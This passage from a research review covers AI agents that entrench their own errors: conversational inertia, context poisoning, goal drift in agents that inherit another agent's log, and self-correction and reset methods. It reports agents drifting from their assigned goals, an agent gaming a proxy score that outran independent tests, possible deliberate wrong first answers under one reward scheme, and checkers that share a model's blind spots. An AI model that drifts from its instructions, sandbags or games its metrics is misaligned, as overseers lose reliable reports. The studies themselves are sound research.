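Gemma's return to bare answers is an example of what Wan and colleagues call conversational inertia. Models learn to follow examples in a prompt, and they seem to treat their own earlier replies in an agent's log as examples too, even when those replies were poor.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in the maze. The researchers started every run from the same position but planted one of two four-step histories. One showed an efficient route to that position (left, left, up, up), and the other showed a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 steps to reach the goal, and it did much worse after the loop. Both histories were the same length and the remaining task was identical, so the length of the history can't explain the difference.

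The bad start still affected the agent after it had left the context. In one version, the agent saw only the last six exchanges, so the planted steps soon dropped out, yet it scored 3.1 out of 100. By then, the agent had probably copied the loop and replaced the planted moves with its own. It scored 32.8 when the software instead cleared everything except the latest exchange at regular intervals.

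Wan and colleagues also found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a reply, it attends strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the log grew, the share of attention on earlier replies rose, the share on observations stayed about the same, and the share on the task instructions fell.

Attention to matching positions makes up only about 2% of all attention in the final layer of Qwen3-8B and 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly a fifth of the attention each model gives to its earlier replies. The measure includes five tokens on either side of the matching position, so attention spread evenly over a 55-token reply would also put a fifth there. Replies that all consist of a thought and then an action would naturally line up too. The pattern is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it, and Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that the pattern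 causes the failures.

Qwen3-8B, which had more of this attention, also repeated its previous action more often than Llama did: in 22% of maze steps compared with 17%, and in 28% of steps in a crafting game compared with 6%. Some repetition is sensible, since walking down a corridor means making the same move several times.

### Training a model to break the pattern

The same researchers trained models to imitate themselves less, without telling them which actions were good. At each step, the model proposed one action after reading its full log and another after reading only the last six exchanges. The software carried out the action based on the full log, so the training situations came from runs that were likely to be going badly. Where the two actions differed, the researchers trained the model to prefer the one based on the short log. They used direct preference optimization, which minimises

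loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a_short | C) / π₀(a_short | C)) − log(π(a_long | C) / π₀(a_long | C))])

Here C is the short log, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the action based on the short log becomes more likely and the other action becomes less likely, relative to π₀. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of actions from each of the eight environments and trained 0.4% of the parameters.

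The table shows average scores out of 100 across the eight environments.

| Model | Full log, before training | Full log, after | Last six exchanges, before training | Last six exchanges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 54.4 | 59.0 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 58.6 | 58.7 |

Training clearly helped Qwen but made almost no difference to Llama, perhaps because Llama imitated itself less to begin with. Nearly half of Qwen's gain with the full log came from WebShop, where its score rose from 23.3 to 40.5. The training pairs came from the same environments used for testing, so Qwen may have learned something about these tasks as well as a general habit. Training on Qwen3-8B's pairs also improved a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose score rose from 50.9 to 52.7.

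Hiding most of the log helped both models more than the training did, by about 10 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because shortening the log removes old observations along with old actions. Shortening the log also doesn't help every model on every task. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on ALFWorld with the full log and 52.5 with the last six exchanges.

### False beliefs in goals and summaries

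A long run eventually produces more text than a model can take in, so many agents replace old parts of the log with summaries. An error in a summary can then persist after the step that produced it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes this happening while Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue.

The software around Gemini logged its actions and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals, and every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play. Much of the model's information about its progress was therefore text that some instance of Gemini had written.

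At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The original mistake came from its training data, not from its earlier messages. For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard its prior knowledge of the game. This avoided several such errors but may have kept the model from using some helpful knowledge.

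Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries. Gemini then took a long time to drop the false belief and would pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case, it proposed walking into a house and out again, hoping a guard would move. A second instance of Gemini, meant to catch these fixations, sometimes caused them. It may have shared the errors because it read the same context.

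These are observations from a few runs, and nobody repeated the runs with corrected notes. Some of the repetition may also have come from the puzzles. Gemini did badly in mazes where the exit looks close but the only route is a long detour, and it could have kept making the same wrong turn there even if its notes had been correct.

Wan and colleagues measured how summaries affect a research agent. They gave it hard questions that required searching the web, and cleared its log every 12 steps. When a second model's summary replaced the log, the agent answered before reaching the step limit in 64% of cases, compared with 29% when nothing replaced the log. But only 37% of these early answers were right, compared with 56% without summaries. So the summaries made the agent overconfident, though its overall score was still slightly higher with them, at 27.7 against 25.0.

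The researchers also read the summaries from 15 failed cases. Ten stated something uncertain as if it were definite. One named *Savannah* as the television series that matched all the clues, then stated that there was no evidence for one of them. Seven left out approaches that had already failed, which could lead an agent to try them again because it had no record of the failure, rather than because it was imitating its log. The researchers did not examine summaries from successful cases, so these errors may be just as common there.

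### When repeated attempts are the right choice

Gemini sometimes succeeded in Pokémon after a long struggle. On one road in the game, it got stuck on a spot it could not walk off because the software pressed buttons too slowly. It tried walking out and using items and moves that normally allow an escape. After four hours, it tried Fly, a move that carries the player to another town, and got away. In another run, Gemini lost to an opponent called Misty, spent more than 24 hours training two suitable Pokémon, and won the rematch.

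A monitor that counted only hours without progress would have treated these episodes and the search for tea alike. One difference is that on the road Gemini kept its goal but changed its method, whereas finding the tea was impossible. But an agent can't always tell from its log that a goal is impossible, because failing to find something in ten places is consistent both with it not existing and with it being in an eleventh.

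Some tasks also require the agent to remember what it has tried. Wan and colleagues tested two kinds of log on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The first grew to 12 exchanges before the software cleared it, and the second always showed the last six. Compared with the second, the first raised the success rate by at least 30 percentage points on nine tasks and lowered it by at least that much on one. It helped, for example, when the agent had to inspect several items and remember which it had already checked.

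The agent did better with the shorter log when it had drawn a wrong conclusion. ALFWorld sometimes responds "nothing happens" even though the action worked. With a longer log, the agent tended to keep believing that the action had failed. In another task, it decided that the problem was unsolvable and kept trying to exit until the software cleared the log.

### Research agents that keep making the same kind of change

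An agent can also narrow its options by repeating what has worked. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve machine-learning code. The agent proposes a change, the software runs the new code, and the change stays if a chosen score improves. The agent then proposes another change, with a record of earlier ones in its context. The researchers ran this for up to 500 rounds on four tasks, such as training a small language model, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

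The changes became much more alike in purpose, with the number of distinct groups falling by 50% to 70%, even though the text of the code stayed as varied as ever. In the language-model task, the first 50 or so rounds included changes to the model's structure and its data. By round 200, 74% of the accepted changes adjusted the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) or its learning-rate schedule. In one stretch of about 30 rounds, the agent raised a warm-up setting from 200 to 240 and then lowered it to 220.

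He and colleagues measured this narrowing by sorting the changes into nine types and calculating the entropy of their distribution. On a task of fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between rounds 30 and 300, which is like going from about six equally common types to about three. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. In a single run of 1,000 rounds, entropy fell further, to 0.94.

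The changes also became less useful than they looked. By round 300, the score that the agent saw had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as results on independent tests. Because its plan appeared to be succeeding, the agent saw no failure to recover from.

The paper suggests three causes that reinforce one another. Models propose some types of change more often because they are common in training data. Small adjustments are also more likely to produce a reliable gain and so be accepted. If π(c) is the probability that the agent proposes a change of type c, and α(c) the probability that the software accepts it, then

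share of accepted changes of type c ∝ π(c) · α(c)

Suppose half of the proposals adjust the optimizer and half alter the model's structure, and the software accepts 20% of the optimizer changes and 5% of the structural ones. Optimizer changes then make up 80% of those accepted. The third cause is that the agent imitates the accepted changes it sees in its context, which raises π(c) for the types that are already common.

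The first two causes produce a lopsided mix, but the mix should stay the same over time unless one of the probabilities changes. Imitation would explain why the mix becomes more lopsided, but so would a simpler process in which the agent runs out of good structural changes. The agent can keep adjusting a learning rate after it has already replaced a component with a better one. Imitation is part of a conceptual account by He and colleagues, who did not test it separately. Hiding the accepted changes from the agent while keeping everything else the same would show how much imitation contributes.

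### Taking over another agent's goals

Agents increasingly hand work to one another, so an agent may start with a log of decisions it didn't make. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. They had agents manage a simulated investment fund. All of the agents drifted when messages in the simulation pushed them towards a competing goal, and they drifted more after pursuing a temporary goal for longer.

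*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent was instructed in its system prompt to maximise profit and ignore emissions, while people in the simulation complained about pollution. GPT-4o-mini drifted from this goal and bought low-emission stocks, but the newer models showed practically no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more steps.

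In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The table summarises the results.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps | After 15 steps of its own and a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the right goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually recognised the right goal but followed it imperfectly | Usually adopted the new goal |
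| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually recognised the right goal but followed it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

A model that can resist pressure from the start may therefore still give way when it inherits the log of a model that has already given way. Reasoning generally helped, as it did in the running-total task. But the inherited log also contained messages praising GPT-4o-mini's change of direction, which the simulation sends once an agent drifts. Models that never drifted didn't see this praise, so it may account for some of the difference.

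The way Menon and colleagues measure drift matters too. They calculate it as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that suit the goal, B_other the money in stocks that suit the competing goal, and B_total the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, drift is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks. A model that takes over a portfolio of wrong stocks therefore starts with a high score, which stays high until it sells them.

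In a longer version, the log included a temporary phase of 32 steps in which the agent was supposed to minimise emissions before switching to profit. Most models that took over this log correctly put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got the score down to zero within 10 steps. Qwen3-235B also failed to sell when it continued a run of its own. It called two holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use their entire budget, but it looks more like a failure to undo old decisions than a change of goal.

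Unclear instructions explain some of the failures. When the researchers removed the sentence about including existing investments, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully from the inherited log, but other models' scores changed little. A temporary phase of 16 steps led to less drift than one of 32, but the longer log also contained more decisions that favoured low emissions, so its length may not be the reason.

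The test with a new goal can't show whether models are more attached to their own history than to another model's, although that was its purpose. No model faced the same change of goal after another model's 15 steps. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning rejected its own earlier work, writing, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It had in fact followed its instructions until the researchers changed them, but nothing in the context recorded the change, so the earlier steps looked like mistakes.

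Models recovered more easily in a simulated hospital emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, but the agent was under pressure to treat the sickest first. After inheriting GPT-4o-mini's log, every newer model except Qwen3-235B returned almost completely to the assigned rule. Some models may already have been inclined for or against this rule, which makes the result harder to compare with the investment test. The task was also simpler, and the agent could reorder the whole queue at any step. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in these tests, dates from 2025, and later models may recover better from an inherited log.

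## Checking in a fresh context and resetting the conversation

Developers can have a fresh copy of a model check a finished answer without seeing the conversation that produced it. They can also clear all or part of a conversation before the model continues. Both methods can reduce consistency pressure, but they don't change the model's weights, so they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

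### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model checks its own claims. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York.

1. The model drafts an answer, a list that wrongly includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
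3. It answers the questions, giving Chicago as Clinton's birthplace.
4. It writes a new list from the draft and the answers, this time without Clinton.

The third step can run with or without the draft in the context. In the simplest version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the context. In others, a new prompt contains only the questions, or each question gets its own prompt. The researchers compared these versions on Llama 65B, an early open model without chat training. The table shows the percentage of correct names in two kinds of list, and a factual accuracy score out of 100 for biographies.

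| Version | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, questions together | 36 | 21 | not tested |
| Draft hidden, each question alone | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

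Hiding the draft added 3 to 7 points in every test. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating false claims that are still in its context. But on the birthplace lists, most of the improvement came from asking the questions at all. On biographies, the biggest gain came from an extra step in which the model compared each new answer with the draft.

The wording of the questions mattered too. On the category lists, 22% of the names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated. Asking "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" instead of "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" keeps the draft's claim out of the fresh context.

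The procedure also removed right answers. The version that worked best on birthplace lists cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. When the researchers asked about each person separately, the model was right about 70% of the time. If the other 30% of checks were wrong, that would help explain why roughly a third of the right names disappeared.

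### Asking a model to review its answer

Developers can also show a model its whole answer and ask it to find any mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the known solution.

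| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday reasoning | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday reasoning | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama-2-70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

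Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the known solution to decide when to stop, which is a large advantage. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed a new option each time it was told it was wrong would rise from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, almost as high as the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with this kind of self-correction.

Without that help, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge their own reasoning, and that asking a model to review its answer can itself push it towards a different one. Rewording the request didn't help.

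Some earlier gains came from review prompts that gave better instructions than the original prompt. On one writing task, a published method had raised the score from 44 to 67. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

Letting copies of a model debate also did worse than a vote. On school mathematics, three copies of GPT-3.5 that read and criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. Voting keeps the answers from influencing each other, but it doesn't fix a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

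### Newer tests of self-correction

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. The benchmark applies several correction methods to a range of models, with about 100 questions per test. Averaged over the models, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy by 5.8 points on school mathematics and 4.2 on harder mathematics, but lowered it by 1.4 on CommonSenseQA. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, gave similar gains.

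The largest gains were on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4% and Self-Refine raised it to 40.7%. But the starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something was probably wrong with the original answers or with how the benchmark parsed them, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

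Outside information can also make a large difference on the benchmark. A method called Reflexion lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 18.8 points when models used only their own knowledge, and raised it by 3.4 points when they could use external tools.

Tie and colleagues conclude that extra correction methods add little to reasoning models, which already check their work. But their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which Tsui classified as a non-reasoning model. QwQ, which is clearly a reasoning model, improved considerably on most tests with these methods.

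In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured separately whether models notice an error and whether they fix it. Three older models attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li then tested them on the ones they had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected on request | Corrected after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
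| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku missed 90% of its errors even though the prompt contained only the question and the solution, and didn't say who wrote the solution. Hiding authorship is therefore not enough when the checker still reads the faulty working. Haiku corrected more errors than it recognised, presumably by solving the problem again without finding the fault. GPT-3.5's score of 82% is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

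The paper's main claim is that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because those errors are "deeper", but DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the confidence intervals overlap. The models also classified their own errors, and the published percentages fit samples of only eight or nine errors per model. The hints gave each model its own guess about where its error was. The paper says these hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek did better with them.

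### Why a fresh copy shares the original's blind spots

Suppose a model wrongly learned in training that a bridge opened in 1931, and then wrote that date in a draft. Hiding the draft from a fresh copy of the model makes no difference, because the copy has the same weights and will give the same date.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers if it has no outside data. The original tests are consistent with this. With the full procedure, Llama 65B wrote more accurate biographies on average than PerplexityAI, a service that looks up documents, but PerplexityAI was more accurate on very rare facts.

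A checker's agreement can therefore be a poor sign that an answer is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answered it. The models' agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 on this test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept.

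The researchers compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. A model that misunderstands a concept the same way each time would show this pattern.

However, the comparison covers only ten models and can't show that making a model more consistent would make it less reliable. Within a single model, self-consistency didn't predict which concepts led to mistakes. The link also weakened substantially when one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes and then judges an incomplete explanation, was left out. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as proof that it is right.

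Using another company's model as the checker may help only partly, because leading models made highly correlated mistakes in several studies that Mancoridis and Hitzig cite.

### What a checker changes in 1,000 answers

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. A checker in a fresh context catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. A second checker, which also reads the model's defence of its answer, catches 30% of the wrong answers and has the same rate of false alarms.

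| | Fresh checker | Checker that sees the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 64% | 40% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 70 of 925 (7.6%) |

The fresh checker cuts the error rate among unflagged answers from 10% to 2.3%. A second fresh checker run on those answers would catch 16 of the remaining 20 errors if the first had missed them by chance. If both checkers tend to miss the same errors, the second might catch none and still flag about 43 more right answers.

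False alarms matter more as models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the fresh checker catches 8 and wrongly flags about 50 correct ones, so only 14% of its flags are justified. Even if the system then fixed all 8 errors, its accuracy would fall if rewriting made more than about one in six of those correct answers wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-4, which started at 95.5% on school mathematics, did worse after reviewing its work.

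### Restarting from the user's messages

In a conversation, a program can remove the model's replies and keep what the user said. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, do this whenever the model suddenly becomes less certain. They measure its average uncertainty in each reply as

H̄ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ Pᵢ(v) log Pᵢ(v)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply and Pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i. If H̄ rises from one reply to the next by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt. A new session answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

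The researchers tested this on Laban and colleagues' split instructions. GPT-4o averaged 75.6 across five tasks with ERGO, compared with 51.4 in an ordinary conversation and 79.2 when it got the whole instruction at once.

The resets probably don't explain all of that gain. GPT-4o had a reset about once every 51 pieces of instruction, and a task has about six pieces, so only about one conversation in eight or nine had a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average score would have risen by about 12 points, not 24. Khalid and colleagues took the comparison scores from the earlier paper, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for much of the rest.

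A smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, with only 50 questions per task, gives better evidence that timing matters. On function-call tasks, resets after a jump in uncertainty raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones, even though the uncertainty method used fewer resets.

ERGO discards everything the model contributed, including correct steps and questions needed to understand the user's replies. Rewriting can also lose details. Llama-3.1-8B had difficulty rewriting prompts that contained large tables, and its table-captioning score fell slightly. The trigger may also miss a mistake already established in the conversation, because Chakrabarti found that uncertainty drops again soon after a fabrication.

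### Clearing and summarising in coding agents

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends clearing the session after two failed corrections and writing a better prompt that includes what the user has learned. According to the guide, this "almost always" works better than a long session full of corrections. The advice draws on the company's experience. It combines two changes, so some of the benefit may come from the better prompt rather than from clearing the session.

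Clearing a session removes failed attempts along with any useful findings that nobody wrote down, so the agent may repeat an approach that already failed. Claude Code also lets users return to an earlier point in the session, which removes only what came later.

When a session gets too long, Claude Code automatically replaces its history with a summary, which is called compaction. Users can tell it what to keep, such as the list of changed files, or summarise only part of the session. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar feature that starts when the context passes a set length. It produces an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward in fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* shows the feature with GPT-6 Astra.

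A summary can carry an error forward, as Gemini's did in Pokémon, and make it harder to detect. Suppose an agent misreads a log and decides that a cache is causing a bug. The summary may record the cache as the cause and omit the log that would have shown otherwise. With OpenAI's format, people can't look for such an error because the item is encrypted.

Anthropic also offers tools that clear old tool results and store notes in memory. Clearing tool results can create the same problem as a summary if it removes the evidence for the model's conclusions but leaves the conclusions in the context. Notes last beyond a single session, so a wrong one can also mislead the model in later sessions, especially if the prompt includes an instruction to trust it, as in one of Chen and colleagues' tests.

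The Claude Code guide recommends having finished work checked by a reviewer in a fresh context, where it sees only the code changes and the criteria, not the reasoning that led to the changes. The guide warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Acting on all of them leads to needless code, so the guide suggests limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

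The guide's first recommendation is to give Claude a check it can run, such as a test suite. A test's result doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it can expose an error that every copy of the model would miss. But a test can only expose errors in the behaviour it covers, and if the same model wrote it, it may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Removing only the faulty message would keep more of the conversation, but it's hard to know which message to remove. The filter that Huang, Choshen and colleagues trained didn't improve the answers. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method for conversations in which the assistant gradually narrows down what the user wants.

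The Loci method starts when the user rejects a proposal. Suppose an assistant is trying to guess an animal and has recorded that it is a bird, is active at night and can't fly. It guesses a kiwi, and the user says no. The remaining candidates are an owl, a nightjar, a penguin and a bat. If the answer is the owl or the nightjar, the assistant must have misunderstood the reply about flying. If it is the penguin, the assistant must have misunderstood the reply about being active at night. If it is the bat, two records are wrong, the one about being a bird and the one about flying.

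Loci gives each candidate x a probability b(x), which is lower the more records it contradicts. The probability that record i is wrong is then

cᵢ = Σ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

where ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if candidate x fits record i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the candidates are equally likely at first and each record is 90% reliable. In the simplest version of the model, an owl then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, as do the nightjar and the penguin, while the bat has 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. After scaling these weights to add up to 1, the record about flying has a 68% chance of being wrong, the one about night 32%, and the one about birds 4%.

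If the highest probability is low, the assistant keeps its records and continues. If the probability is very high, the assistant deletes the suspect record, which the paper calls masking. If the probability is in between, the assistant asks the user to confirm the record. The table shows the average number of extra exchanges needed after a first failure, in guessing games between language models and in a test based on requests such as finding a cheap hotel.

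| Method | Guessing games | Hotel and similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Confirm records, latest first | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Restarting set the assistant back more in the guessing games, where it had to ask everything again and could make new mistakes, than with hotel requests, where a few direct questions recovered the lost details. In the hotel test, deleting every suspect record without asking worked even better than the full method.

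The researchers also had the assistant's own model, Llama-3.1-8B, pick the records most likely to be wrong. Extra exchanges fell by 41% when they used Loci's choices instead. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misunderstandings that caused the errors also affected the diagnosis. A small model might also be bad at this task even when the errors aren't its own.

Loci needs a list of everything the user could want and assumes the user doesn't change their mind. These conditions suit a booking system better than an essay or a long programming session. Masking can also delete a correct record, and asking the user to confirm a record takes up their time.

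### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to respond differently to its earlier answers, without hiding them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, gets a message saying there might be an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the known solution, but the model isn't told before its second answer whether the first was right.

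Simpler training methods failed. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, its accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 41.2% between the first and second answers. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right mostly taught it not to change its answers. Another version, trained on pairs of wrong and right answers, became better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. This is a reason for caution about Nam and colleagues' method of training on planted errors.

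Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts had a different problem. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so this training does little to teach it to correct its answers.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers count, and the reward for the second is

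r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 2. In principle, a model could exploit this by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, but there is little sign of that. First-answer accuracy rose on mathematics and fell by only about one point on programming.

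| Model and test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On mathematics, nearly all of the improvement between the two attempts came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, while on programming, most of it came from correcting more wrong answers. Adding "Wait" after an error, as Tsui did, encourages a model to recheck its answer, whereas SCoRe also teaches it when to leave an answer unchanged.

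Some of the gain came from correction itself rather than from having a second try. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while spending half the budget on first answers and half on correcting them raised it by 10.5%. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so they caution that later rounds may be less effective.

Later methods, including MAIGO and the one by Liu and colleagues, extend this kind of training to longer conversations. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which Morosini and colleagues cite on errors that persist across turns, also uses reinforcement learning, with "single-turn anchors". Such training could let a model keep the useful parts of its history, which a reset would delete, but the model would still have to recognise which parts are wrong.
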